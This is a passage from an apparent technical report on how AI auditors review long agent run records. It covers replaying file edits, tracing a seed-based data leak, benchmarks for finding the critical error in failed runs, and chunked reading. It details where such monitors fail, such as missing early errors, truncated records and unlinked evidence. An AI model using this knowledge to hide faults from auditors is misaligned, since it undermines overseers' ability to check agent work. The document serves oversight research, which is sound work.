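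Real agents do reverse their own work. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, rebuilt the code after each edit in software-repair runs and measured how much of a known correct fix it contained. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the correct fix 15% of the way through, replaced it at 46% and never restored it. In successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the share of edits that moved the code away from a fix ranged from 0.9% for GPT-5.2-codex to 16.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. (This leaves out edits that made no difference to the measure.)

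Some changes are hard to replay. The command "git checkout" followed by a file name can undo all of an agent's edits to that file, but it contains none of the code it removes. Gupta and colleagues' program handles this case, but it doesn't run arbitrary commands, so it can't exactly reproduce changes the agent made with the text-editing tool sed or a Python script. *ProgramBench* (2026) describes replaying the commands that modify files, including sed, and saving a snapshot after each turn. This method could still miss changes when a training script rewrites a file as a side effect.

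An edit command also shows only that the agent tried to change a file. Zhang and Agrawala (2026) point out in *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis* that the same word expresses an intention in a tool call and an observation in the result. Peng and colleagues therefore count only edits that the tool's response confirms. If they can't replay an edit, they stop the reconstruction there and resume at the next complete copy of the file.

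How much work this takes depends on the agent. In the *ProgramBench* runs, where the task was to write a program from scratch, GPT-5.4 modified files only 1.2 times per run on average, and in 39.5% of runs it never changed an existing file. An agent that runs many experiments will probably leave a longer history.

Even with a complete history of the edits, the auditor has to place edits and executions on the same timeline, because an edit has no effect until the agent runs the file. If the agent had changed the seed at step 210 but not rerun the split script, the training data would still have come from seed 7 and there would have been no leak.

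### Fault B as a dependency graph

The graph below shows what the final test score depends on. Each arrow leads from something to what the agent made with it.

```
split script, step 40 (seed 7)
  + edit, step 210 (seed 19)
  → split script as run at step 210
  → saved training file
  → 48 trained models ────────────────┐
                                      ├→ test score
evaluation script, step 610 (seed 7)  │
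  → rebuilt "test" set ───────────────┘
```

The leak is that some recordings are in both the saved training file and the rebuilt test set. To find it without opening the data, an auditor has to trace both back to their seeds.

| Fact needed | Where it is | Words it shares with other facts | What happens if the auditor misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The split script shuffles by a seed and saves three files | Step 40 | "seed", "shuffle", the file names | The change of seed looks unimportant |
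| The seed changes from 7 to 19 | Edit at step 210 | "seed" | The seeds seem to match |
| The agent runs the split script again | Command at step 210 | The script's name | The auditor can't tell which seed produced the saved files |
| The training runs load the saved files | Training script or configuration | The file names | The auditor can't tell which split the models trained on |
| The evaluation script shuffles again with seed 7 | Step 610 | "seed", "shuffle" | The auditor may assume that the script loads the saved test file |

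The two scripts and the edit contain the contradiction, and the other facts confirm that it affected the models. Most omissions leave a gap that a careful auditor could notice. But to an auditor who misses the edit, the seeds appear to match, so that auditor may be more confident that the evaluation is sound than one who never looked at the seeds.

Searching for words that the scripts and the edit share is of limited help. A search for "seed" would find both scripts and the edit, but machine-learning code also uses seeds to set a model's starting weights, so the search would probably also return lines from all 48 training runs. A search for the name of the saved test file would not find the evaluation script, because the bug is that the script doesn't load that file. The agent's reasoning at step 210 is about a species with too few validation recordings, and it may not mention testing or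 leakage.

An auditor that recalls every fact still has to put the facts in order and compare the right two. A 200,000-token window makes this harder, because the edit and the evaluation script may fall into separate pieces of the record.

### Training models to track files

Peng and colleagues tried to teach such skills by turning recorded agent trajectories into questions of three kinds.

Retrieval questions require the model to reproduce one item exactly, such as the fifth result of a particular search or the contents of a file at a particular read by the agent. The results of a search share a topic, so the model can't identify the right one by topic alone.

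Aggregation questions require the model to combine at least two sources. One example includes 111 pieces of evidence (about 107,000 tokens in total), among them three versions of a file that an app uses to request notifications. The model must compare these versions with the server's code and decide which of six statements are true.

State-tracking questions come closest to fault B. Some require the model to give a file's complete contents just before or after its K-th edit, at the end of the run, or after undoing the last few edits. Others require it to identify the operation that last wrote, first introduced or removed a fragment of text. In one example, an agent adds two font-size settings to a style file in its first edit, then changes another part of the file in its second. The first edit is still the last one that wrote those settings, although the second is more recent. When a question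 requires a whole file, Peng and colleagues cut the trajectory before the agent next reads that file, so that the model can't copy the answer.

They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small open-weight model, on 10 billion tokens of this material and 30 billion tokens of other text, then fine-tuned it to work as an agent. For comparison, they fine-tuned one copy without the extra training and gave another the same amount of training on raw trajectories.

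| Test | Fine-tuning only | With raw trajectories | With all three kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.1 | 53.6 | 54.4 |
| Harder software repair (SWE-bench Pro) | 24.2 | 35.9 | 36.4 |
| Following links (GraphWalks) | 24.1 | 31.4 | 32.3 |
| Analysing many documents (CorpusQA) | 55.9 | 61.8 | 63.8 |
| Counting and comparing entries (Oolong-Synth) | 53.2 | 56.7 | 58.5 |

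The full method gained 5 to 12 points over fine-tuning alone, but most of that gain came from training on raw trajectories. The questions added between 0.5 and 2.0 points. A version trained only on state tracking scored 53.1 and 35.9 on the two software tests, no better than training on raw trajectories. It scored 4.9 points higher than raw-trajectory training on GSM-Infinite, a set of arithmetic problems in which later quantities depend on earlier ones.

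Training on agent records therefore seems useful, but the evidence that the special questions help is weaker. Peng and colleagues also report no scores on state-tracking questions, so their results don't show whether the trained model can work out which version of a file existed at a given step.

### Finding the pieces and combining them

An auditor can miss a link because it never finds one of the linked items, or because it finds both and fails to connect them. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) largely removed the problem of finding the items by using short prompts that contained everything the model needed. It tested 15 open-weight models with reasoning switched off, so they had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

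In one test, the prompt listed the connections among 50 to 60 points. Models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families named a point directly connected to a given starting point 99% to 100% of the time, but named a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. No model listed all the points two links away in more than 12% of cases.

The same three families did much better on chains of facts about people and works under invented names, even though each prompt included 16 similar chains as decoys. They answered at least 94% of questions correctly about chains of up to three facts. With six facts, Kimi did best of the three, answering 29% correctly.

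The difference probably comes from branching. Each fact in a chain leads to only one other, but points in the first test had about three connections on average, so the model had to follow several paths and discard points it could reach more directly. Tracing one file through its edits is like following the chain, while finding everything that a change of seed affected is like searching the network of points. Detkov and colleagues' results suggest that a model shouldn't attempt that search in a single step.

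*Omanic* (2026) reports that models answering directly got only about 60% of multi-step questions right, even when they had answered every component question correctly. When they wrote out their reasoning, they made fewer errors at each step, but errors were still more common in later steps.

In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated finding the relevant files from combining the information in them. They took tests from real Python projects, hid each test's expected value, and had models predict it by tracing the code through several files. In one condition, the model received exactly the files that the test runs, about 10,000 tokens. In the others, it received 10,000 or 30,000 tokens of files selected by keyword search. The table shows the share of 858 problems that each of four models, out of the seven tested, solved at the first attempt.

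| Model | Exact files | Search, 10,000 tokens | Search, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 66.6% | 54.1% | 55.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.4% | 53.9% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7% | 50.7% | 51.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 with search failed on 41.5% of the problems. Supplying the exact files removed about a quarter of those failures, but tripling the amount of retrieved code removed none. Some of the remaining answers had the right value in the wrong format, so poor reasoning doesn't explain every failure. The models tested are from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

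In a second task, models had to list the files that a test runs. Even when the prompt contained no irrelevant files, GPT-4.1-Mini named only 36% of the correct files, although 91% of the files it named were correct. An auditor that did the same would report mostly real links but miss most of the links that exist. Wang and colleagues say in one place that the prompt included every correct file and in another that it included only a subset, so part of the shortfall may be due to files missing from the prompt.

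Other studies also find that models fail to use what they have retrieved. In *ContextBench* (2026), every coding agent tested found relevant code that it didn't use in its final repair. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) examined scientific questions that require several passages. Even when a model had retrieved all of them, failure to combine them accounted for an average of 58.6% of errors. GPT-5 was more likely to miss evidence entirely, while Mistral's model usually found it but often failed to use it.

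The same distinction appears in much longer inputs. On GraphWalks, which tests following links, Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 45.4% on inputs above 128,000 tokens, according to LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* page. The last two scored almost the same on the eight-request retrieval test, so a team choosing an auditor can't infer a model's skill at following links from its retrieval score.

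### From code repositories to run records

A repository in these tests has one version of each file, while a run record may contain several under the same name. An auditor that opens the wrong version can reach the wrong conclusion even if its reasoning is sound. In a repository, import statements and function names also mark many of the links. In a run record, the only sign that a log belongs to a particular run may be their order. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) includes a task closer to an auditor's work, in which a system starts from the output of a failure and has to find the source files that caused it.

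Patient records resemble run records in that entries accumulate over time and later ones can supersede earlier ones. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 correctly answered 37.8% of questions about such records that needed one step and 23.5% of those that needed four. Giving a model selected passages, rather than leaving it to find them, didn't significantly reduce the decline. However, GPT-5.4 also failed most of the one-step questions, so the number of steps explains only part of its difficulty.

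An auditor has some advantages over the models in these studies. In *RepoReasoner* a model has to predict what a program will return, whereas a run record often contains the output. An auditor can also write out its reasoning, reopen files and replay edits with a program, none of which the models in *ImplicitHop* could do. But the bird-sound record was twenty times as long as the longest inputs in *RepoReasoner*.

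The gap between finding evidence and combining it probably also exists for run records, but the percentages from these experiments don't carry over. None of the experiments measures how often a model matches the right version of a file to the run that used it. Researchers could test this by planting fault B in real records in two forms, one where the agent changes the seed with a one-line edit and one where it reprints the whole split script. If auditors caught the leak much more often after a reprint, their misses after the one-line edit would probably come from trouble reconstructing the file rather than trouble comparing the two scripts.

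## Finding the step where a run went wrong

An auditor that has found a fault still has to work out where it began. Anything that depends on the faulty step is suspect, but earlier or independent results may still be sound. In most research on this problem, the auditor knows from a test that the agent didn't complete its task and has to name the step where the run went wrong.

### The counterfactual test

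Researchers usually look for the critical error, which *TrajDebug* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest decisive error in a failed run. A step contains a decisive error if the run would have succeeded with that step's action corrected, every earlier step unchanged, and the rest of the run unfolding correctly.

*Who Broke the System?* (2026) gives a formal version. Let R(τ, t) be the trajectory τ with step t corrected and everything after it run again. Then

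K(τ) = {t : R(τ, t) succeeds} and t\* = min K(τ)

where K(τ) is the set of decisive steps and t\* is the critical one. In this version the same agents carry on after the correction, so they can make new mistakes or repeat old ones.

The two versions can give different answers. Suppose an agent mistypes a file name at step 3, fixes it at step 4, and fails because of a bad plan at step 50. The typing mistake is critical on a literal reading of Qi and colleagues' definition, because if everything after a corrected step 3 goes right, the agent never makes the bad plan. They avoid this by telling annotators to ignore mistakes that the agent later corrects. The problem mostly disappears under the formal version, because the same agent would probably still make the bad plan.

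However, an agent's results vary between runs, so a rerun may succeed by luck even if the corrected step made no difference. A proper test would repeat the rest of the run several times with the correction and several times without it, then compare the success rates. This takes a lot of time and compute for a run that took days, so annotators normally decide by reading the trajectory.

In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) marked the critical step in each of 102 failed coding runs. They wrote corrections for 30 of those steps and let the agent continue from there, and all 30 runs succeeded. This is good evidence that the marked steps mattered, but they report no reruns without the correction, and a correction written by someone who has studied the failure may give the agent a useful hint.

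### When several errors contribute

The counterfactual test may find no critical error in the bird-sound record, even though the record contains three faults. Suppose that success means a sound report. If the agent had never written the code that falls back to the test file, fault A would be gone, but the agent would presumably still have written the leaky evaluation script and left 43 training runs out of the report. Correcting only the script or only the omission would likewise leave two faults. K(τ) is therefore empty, because no single correction makes the report sound.

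An auditor can avoid this by looking for the origin of each fault separately. For fault B, either of two corrections would have kept training recordings out of the test set. The agent could have loaded the saved test file at step 610, or it could have left the seed at 7 at step 210, so that the two shuffles matched. Step 210 is earlier, but the agent had a good reason to change the seed there. An auditor who uses the counterfactual test therefore still has to judge which actions were mistakes.

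Wang and colleagues avoided most of these cases by keeping only runs in which exactly one test failed, since several failing tests may have several causes. This cut their collection from 364 runs to 102. Some discarded runs may still have had a single cause, because one bad edit can break many tests, but the benchmark is clearly skewed towards failures that fit the definition.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the target as the earliest step that introduces an error relevant to the failure and still unrepaired at the end. The paper also lists a benchmark that uses the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. That point can come much later than the mistake, since an agent often has many chances to notice a bad decision and reverse it. Two auditors using different definitions could therefore correctly name steps far apart in the same run.

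### What becomes of a mistake

Qi and colleagues describe a customer-service run of 49 steps that shows why the critical error can be hard to pick out. A customer asks an airline's agent to move two flights and to upgrade to business class if it costs no more than $200. The airline's rules require the same cabin on every flight in a reservation. The table lists five of the agent's nine errors.

| Step | Mistake | What becomes of it |
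|---|---|---|
| 9 | Ignores the customer's preferred hours when searching for flights | Repaired, since the next turn still produces a suitable flight |
| 13 | Leaves a $30 insurance fee out of a calculation | Repeated at steps 19 and 23, and repaired only after more than half the run's length |
| 25 | Offers to upgrade only the outbound flight | Repeated at steps 27 and 31, and never repaired |
| 33 | Proposes a split payment that the booking system doesn't support | Repeated at step 41, and never repaired |
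| 39 | Retries a gift card that has already failed | Repeated at step 43, and never repaired |

Step 25 is the critical error. When the agent tries to book the upgrade, the system charges business fares for both flights, and the $725 total is more than the gift card holds. The agent mistakes this for a payment problem, tries other ways to pay, and finally transfers the customer to a human. An auditor reading backwards would see the payment failures first. The agent could have prevented them by turning down the partial upgrade, but not by including the insurance fee, because the plan would still have been impossible.

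To find out how common each outcome is, Qi and colleagues had three annotators check all 1,373 steps of 50 failed runs from two earlier benchmarks. A step counted as an error only if all three marked it and cited evidence. They found 381 errors, or 7.62 per run. The benchmarks had already labelled 50 of these as critical errors. The other 331 divide as follows.

| Outcome of the non-critical errors | Number | Share |
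|---|---|---|
| The agent later repaired it | 205 | 61.9% |
| It persisted to the end of the run | 104 | 31.4% |
| The agent never repaired it, but nothing later depended on it | 22 | 6.6% |

An example of a dormant error is miscounting four search results as two when no later decision uses the count.

Finding an error is therefore not enough to explain a failure. If these runs had similar numbers of errors, an auditor that found every error and picked one at random would identify the critical one just over 13% of the time. Discarding the repaired and dormant errors would narrow the choice, but only to an average of about three errors per run.

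The exact percentages are less certain than they look because the annotators often disagreed about what became of each error. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.378, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Qi and colleagues write that they kept a label only when all three annotators agreed, but the three groups include all 331 errors. With agreement that low, they must have settled some disagreements in another way.

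### How often models name the right step

Qi and colleagues then built a larger benchmark of 486 failed runs. Of these, 400 runs averaging 29.3 steps come from τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for airlines and shops. The other 86 average 119.7 steps and come from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems. The researchers tested seven models by giving each one a failed run, telling it that the run had failed, and asking it to name the critical step. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the annotators' step exactly.

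| Model | Customer service (400 runs) | Software (86 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.3% | 12.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 46.8% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.8% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.5% | 10.5% |

The software scores range from 6 to 15 correct answers out of 86, so the ranking in that column means little. The gap between the columns is much larger than the differences among models.

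Their own system, TrajDebug, runs on Qwen3-235B. It first checks each step for a conflict with something it can quote, then sorts the errors by whether the agent repaired them and whether they had a lasting effect, and chooses the critical error from those that still matter. It scored 52.8% on customer service and 24.4% on software, using about 40 times as many tokens as a single prompt. In 42% of its failures across all the benchmarks they used, TrajDebug never detected the critical error. In another 40%, it had the right step among its final candidates but chose a different one.

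When Qi and colleagues grouped runs by length, every method they compared with TrajDebug fell from 35–50% on short runs to below 15% on long ones. TrajDebug stayed above 20% in the longest group.

### Is length the cause?

Accuracy could fall with length even for a model that used all of a long text perfectly, because longer runs have more steps to choose from and, in the pilot, also contained more errors. A random guess would be right about once in 29 tries on the average customer-service run and once in 120 on the average software run. The best model was right about 15 times as often as that on customer service and 21 times as often on software. This comparison is crude, since only some steps are plausible answers.

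The long runs also come from different tasks. Qi and colleagues tested the same seven models on runs from GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants. Those runs averaged 28.7 steps, almost the same as the customer-service runs, but the models averaged 30% instead of 46%. On ALFWorld, where an agent moves around a simulated household, they averaged 13% at 60 steps, slightly below their score on software runs twice as long. *CodeTracer* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4's F1 score for identifying faulty steps in coding runs fell from 17.7 on easy cases to 13.2 on hard ones. The hard cases also used more than twice as many tokens, so the drop could be due to difficulty, length or both.

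Truncation is a more serious problem for the comparison. Qi and colleagues cut each step to at most 2,048 characters and each run to 16,384 tokens. At four characters per token, only 32 steps of the maximum length would fit. The models may never have received much of a long software run, including the critical step. Raising the step limit to 8,192 characters did not improve average accuracy, but Qi and colleagues don't mention raising the limit for the whole run. If that limit stayed the same, fewer of the longer steps would have fit. TrajDebug, which normally works from compressed versions of the steps, also did much worse with truncated text.

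Exact scoring is strict, particularly when one mistake covers several steps. In a travel-planning run from LongRCA Bench, an agent records five hotels at steps 73 to 77 and misreads their nightly prices as totals for two nights. The official answer is step 73, but the agent later chooses the hotel from step 74. An auditor that answered 74 would be marked wrong, though its explanation could be just as useful. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) treats human labels as "reference regions" for a similar reason. But strictness explains little of the gap between the two columns. When Qi and colleagues also accepted answers up to three steps early, the average rose from 46% to 55% on customer service and from 14% to 20% on software.

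The software labels are also less reliable. Kappa for the critical step was 0.91 on customer service and 0.67 on software. The software figure excludes the 24 runs, out of the original 110, on which no two annotators chose the same step. Even so, pairs of annotators agreed on about two thirds of the remaining runs, far more often than any model matched the final label.

On longer runs, human agreement can be much worse. LongRCA Bench contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156.3 steps. In the part that several people annotated, pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had experts settle the disagreements. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five existing methods found 13.2% of the steps in the final labels, and their own method found 24.1%. The five existing methods scored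 30.4% to 36.4% on Who&When, a benchmark with much shorter runs, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the tasks and workflows also differ, so length may not explain the whole drop.

A comparison from Qi and colleagues' labelling process suggests that missing information greatly lowers the models' benchmark scores. Before the annotators started, three of the models proposed a critical step for each run, using the full run, the correct task specification and the details of the failing tests. On the same 86 software runs, GPT-5.4's agreement with the final labels rose from 10% in the benchmark test to 56% in this setting. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 17% to 49%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 17% to 31%. The annotators saw these proposals, which probably raised the agreement somewhat. But the runs were equally long in both settings, so their length can't by itself explain the low benchmark scores.

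Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy did not decline steadily as runs got longer. Their system, also called TrajAudit, identified the exact step in 46.7% of runs with 53 to 70 steps and 55.0% of runs with 71 or more. There were only 102 runs in total, so these groups are small and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Overall, these studies show that models are poor at finding the origin of a failure in long runs, but they don't show how much of that is due to length. Researchers could measure the effect of length by taking failed runs with agreed labels and inserting harmless steps, such as opening unrelated files, while leaving the task and the error unchanged.

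### Early errors leave no visible change

TrajAudit locates errors in coding agents' runs. It starts from the failed test and asks a model which phase of the work probably went wrong. It then hides tool output that contains neither a code change nor a word such as "error" or "exception", though an investigating model can reopen any of it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, TrajAudit found the exact step where the run went wrong in 52.0% of runs, compared with 30.4% for the best earlier methods.

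When the critical error was in the first fifth of the run, accuracy fell to 19% to 26%, depending on the model. When the error was 35% to 65% of the way through, accuracy was 54% to 57%.

This is the reverse of the lost-in-the-middle pattern, but the two results don't conflict. The 2023 experiment moved the same answer to different positions, whereas early and late errors in a coding run are of different kinds. An early error is often a misreading of the task or a flawed plan, while a later one may be a bad edit to code that had been correct. TrajAudit also hides most of the tool output at first, so a step's position in the run is a poor guide to how much text surrounds it when the model reads it.

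Wang and colleagues attribute the result to whether the auditor has earlier correct work to compare with the error. An error in the middle follows a stretch of correct work, and the change in behaviour shows where it happened. After an early error, every later step rests on the same wrong assumption, and the steps are consistent with one another. TrajAudit then tends to choose a later step, where the flawed plan first appears in code or the damage becomes obvious. Of its wrong answers, 81% were too late, by an average of 14.5 steps. Some of this skew toward late answers is unavoidable, because an error near the start has few earlier steps to choose by mistake.

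Suppose the task in the bird-sound record had asked for the average accuracy across species, and the agent had decided at step 10 to measure accuracy over all recordings instead. Every script and log would then use the same wrong measure. An auditor could find the mistake by comparing step 10 with the task description, but not by comparing neighbouring steps. Many real failures are probably like this. Among the software runs in Qi and colleagues' benchmark for which annotators agreed on the type of conflict, 73.4% of critical errors contradicted the task, while 24.1% contradicted something earlier in the run. An auditor should therefore be given the task description with every part of the record it reads.

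### Finding every error

An auditor that needs to find more than one origin of a failure can try to list all the errors in the run. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this. It contains 148 agent records, in which experts marked 841 errors by place and type. Most of the records come from GAIA questions and about 30 from software repairs. The main score, joint accuracy, requires both the right place and the right type. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% overall. Three of the eight models tested couldn't load all the software records, which averaged more than 600,000 tokens. Scores tended to be lower on longer records, though the correlation between length and joint accuracy was modest, at −0.29.

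Later studies have used TRAIL with newer models. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 assess each step separately and added checks on the whole run. The newest scores are from October 2026, when, in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues tested Sauron, a system that queries the record and checks each claim against its source.

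| Study | Model | Method | Joint accuracy, GAIA | Joint accuracy, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whole record at once | 18% | 5% |
| Madvil and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Whole record at once | 15% | 1% |
| Madvil and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Step by step | 62% | 64% |
| Sanayei and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | Whole record at once | 22% | 4% |
| Sanayei and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sauron | 44% | 10% |

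Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, report smaller gains from repeatedly prompting a model to look for evidence it hasn't examined. Over four rounds, joint accuracy across all of TRAIL rose from 14.3% to 20.7% for GPT-5.5 and from 13.3% to 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The step-by-step scores in the table may not measure the same thing as the others, so they may not be as large an improvement as they look. Madvil and colleagues describe joint accuracy as the share of the auditor's reported errors that match a label, while Sanayei and colleagues describe it as the share of labelled errors that the auditor finds. An auditor that reported only its surest finding could do well on the first measure and badly on the second, so 62% and 44% don't show which system is better. Madvil and colleagues also work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation tools. Within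 each study, though, the same model did much better when it examined the record in parts than when it read everything at once.

Models that read the whole record at once have hardly improved on TRAIL since 2025, although they have become much better at retrieving passages from long inputs. TRAIL's labels may be part of the reason. In one record, an agent repeats the same malformed tool call. The annotators placed the error on the tool's response at steps 4 and 5 but on the model's message at steps 6 and 7, so an auditor that consistently chose either one would lose marks. Two error types, deviating from the goal and not complying with instructions, also overlap so much that annotators gave both to the same behaviour.

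Knowing where an error occurred is more useful for tracing a fault than knowing its type, and systems score higher when only location is graded. Sauron located 77% of the labelled errors in GAIA records and 57% in software records when run with GPT-5.6 Terra, which was much cheaper than running it with Sol. But this measure doesn't penalize false alarms, so an auditor can raise its score by flagging more steps.

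## Reading the record in chunks

If a record is too long for the auditor's context window, the auditor can skip part of it or read it in pieces. Reading in pieces may also help when the whole record fits, because models tend to miss more when they read a long text than a short one.

### Cutting out the middle

Truncation means dropping whatever doesn't fit. It is a common default because it takes almost no work. Programs often keep the beginning of a record, which holds the task, and the end, which holds the result.

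*UniClawBench* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a careful version of this. It has 400 everyday computer tasks, and a GPT-5.4 judge checks each agent's work against a hidden list of criteria. If a transcript is very long, the judge first gets only the beginning and end, with a marker in place of the middle. The complete transcript is stored in files of at most 80 kilobytes, with an index of the events each file covers. The judge may open a particular file if specific evidence seems to be missing, but its instructions forbid reading all the files because that would exceed its token budget.

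On 50 sampled runs, the judge's pass or fail decision matched the majority of three human experts 92% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of those transcripts were long enough to truncate, and the judge could also inspect the files the agent had saved. Truncation probably does little harm here, since many of the criteria concern the finished product.

An auditor looking for an unknown fault is at a greater disadvantage, because it may have no sign that anything is missing. The first and last 50,000 tokens of the bird-sound record would include the final report and the original split script, but not the warning that reveals fault A, and probably not the change of seed that caused fault B.

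### Split, read and merge

Chunking covers the whole record in four steps:

1. A program splits the record into chunks.
2. Each chunk goes to a reader, which is a separate call to a language model, with instructions on what to report.
3. The program collects the readers' findings, each with its place in the record.
4. An aggregator merges the findings into one verdict.

The readers don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel. Chunking adds few tokens if their findings are short. Suppose 30 readers each receive 1,000 tokens of instructions and return 500 tokens of findings. The instructions and the aggregator's input then add about 45,000 tokens to a record of 600,000, or 7.5%. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* that chunking can cost less than a single reading if the readers run on a cheaper model.

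### Where to cut

The simplest program cuts the record every 20,000 tokens, regardless of content. Two facts less than 20,000 tokens apart can still end up in different chunks, with a probability equal to their distance divided by the chunk length. For a command and a warning 2,000 tokens later, that is 10%. In the bird-sound record, training logs take up nearly half the text, so about 14 of the 29 cuts would land inside a log. One reader would then see the start of a training run without its final score, and the next would see the score, but maybe not the run number.

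Cutting between steps avoids most of this. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to match related steps, such as a tool request and its result, and then shift the chunk boundaries to keep them together where possible. Chunks cut this way vary in length, and a single step with a very long output may still need splitting.

A program can also divide the material by its structure. *ToM* (Guo, Li and colleagues) does this with the headings of long documents, because readers that work on chunks in isolation miss distant connections and can produce conflicting findings. The equivalent for a run record is to collect every version and edit of a file in one chunk. This would put the two seeds of the split script side by side, but the evaluation script, as a different file, would go to another reader. Grouping by file also removes the edits from the timeline, so each edit needs its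 step number for the auditor to tell whether the agent ran the script afterwards.

Overlapping chunks repeat the end of one chunk at the start of the next. An overlap of 1,000 tokens keeps related passages together if they span up to about 1,000 tokens, but doesn't help if they are farther apart. When Xu and colleagues added such an overlap to 16,000-token chunks, a Llama model's score on answering questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54, while its score on summarizing rose from 0.24 to 0.25. Overlap can also lead an auditor to count a training run twice if it appears in both chunks.

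Deng and colleagues handle distant links differently, by giving each reader one chunk in full and a short summary of every other chunk. A reader can then see that a later part of the run used a value from its own chunk, if the summary of that part mentions it. With 30 chunks of 20,000 tokens and summaries of 500 tokens, each reader would receive 14,500 tokens of summaries on top of its own chunk, which increases the reading by nearly three quarters.

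### Three sources of loss

Xu and colleagues have a framework for working out what goes wrong when a chunked reading fails. Let S be a score above 0 and at most 1, y\* the correct answer, â the findings that the readers actually return, and h the aggregator that merges them. Let a\* be the best findings that readers could return in the required format, and h\* the best possible aggregator for those findings. Then

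S(h(â)) / S(y\*) = [S(h\*(a\*)) / S(y\*)] × [S(h(a\*)) / S(h\*(a\*))] × [S(h(â)) / S(h(a\*))]

The left side is the share of the ideal score that the whole system keeps. Each ratio on the right measures one kind of loss:

- The first ratio is below 1 if the answer can't be fully recovered even with perfect readers and a perfect aggregator. This is task noise, and it arises when the answer depends on links between chunks that the findings don't preserve.
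- The second is below 1 if the actual aggregator mishandles perfect findings, which is aggregator noise.
- The third is below 1 if the readers make mistakes within their own chunks. This is model noise, and it tends to grow with chunk length.

If ρ is any of these ratios, the corresponding loss is L = −log ρ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

L(system) = L(task) + L(aggregator) + L(model)

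For example, ratios of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80 multiply to 0.684. In natural logarithms the losses are 0.105, 0.051 and 0.223, which add up to 0.380 after rounding. More than half of the loss comes from the readers, so a better aggregator would not help much.

The equation holds for any chunked system because the intermediate terms cancel. It sorts failures into kinds but doesn't predict how large each will be. The three losses are hard to measure separately because a test normally gives only the final score, so Xu and colleagues infer them from how scores change with chunk size and instructions.

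Their example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list shows how much the result depends on the readers' instructions. Suppose one chunk contains 4, 19 and 23, and another contains 7, 12 and 30. The answer is 7. If each reader returns the second-smallest number in its chunk, the aggregator receives 19 and 12 and can't recover the answer. If each returns its two smallest, the aggregator receives 4, 19, 7 and 12 and can pick out 7. This always works because any other number in a chunk has at least two numbers smaller than it.

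Xu and colleagues had a model, the planner, rewrite the original question into instructions for the readers and the aggregator. This worked visibly better than giving every reader the original question. They attribute the gap to aggregator noise, but by their own definitions some of it looks like task noise, because the aggregator can't recover a value that no reader reported.

### When should chunking win?

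Xu and colleagues also argue that, beyond some input length, weak models reading chunks will outperform a strong model reading everything at once. They assume that the strong model's loss L(T) grows faster than linearly with the input length T, so that L(T)/T increases without limit. They also assume that the chunks have a fixed size and that each adds at most a fixed amount of loss, including its share of the loss from merging. The total loss from chunking then grows at most linearly with T, so the strong model's loss eventually exceeds it.

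The first assumption can't hold at every length on a task where guessing sometimes works. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions scores about 50%, so its loss never exceeds 0.69. The assumption can still hold over a useful range. When GPT-4o had to find the Kth smallest or largest number in a list, its accuracy was 63% at 32,000 tokens, 54% at 64,000 and 33% at 128,000. Its loss rose by 0.15 between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, then by an average of 0.25 per 32,000 tokens up to 128,000. But when GPT-4o had to retrieve a value by its key, it scored 100% at every length up to 128,000 tokens, so chunking could not have improved its accuracy. Current models retrieve passages well from much longer inputs, so for retrieval the crossover length may be longer than most run records.

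The second assumption excludes the cases that matter most for fault B. If the readers don't report the seeds, the aggregator can't find the leak, no matter how long the record is or how good the readers are. The aggregator's input also grows with the record. At 500 tokens of findings per chunk, it would have to read 150,000 tokens for a record of 6 million, which brings back the problem that chunking was meant to solve.

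### What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues tested six tasks on inputs of 128,000 tokens, with chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. For two of the models, the table compares the score from reading the whole input at once with the score at the best chunk size. Scores run from 0 to 1, but the measure differs between tasks, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

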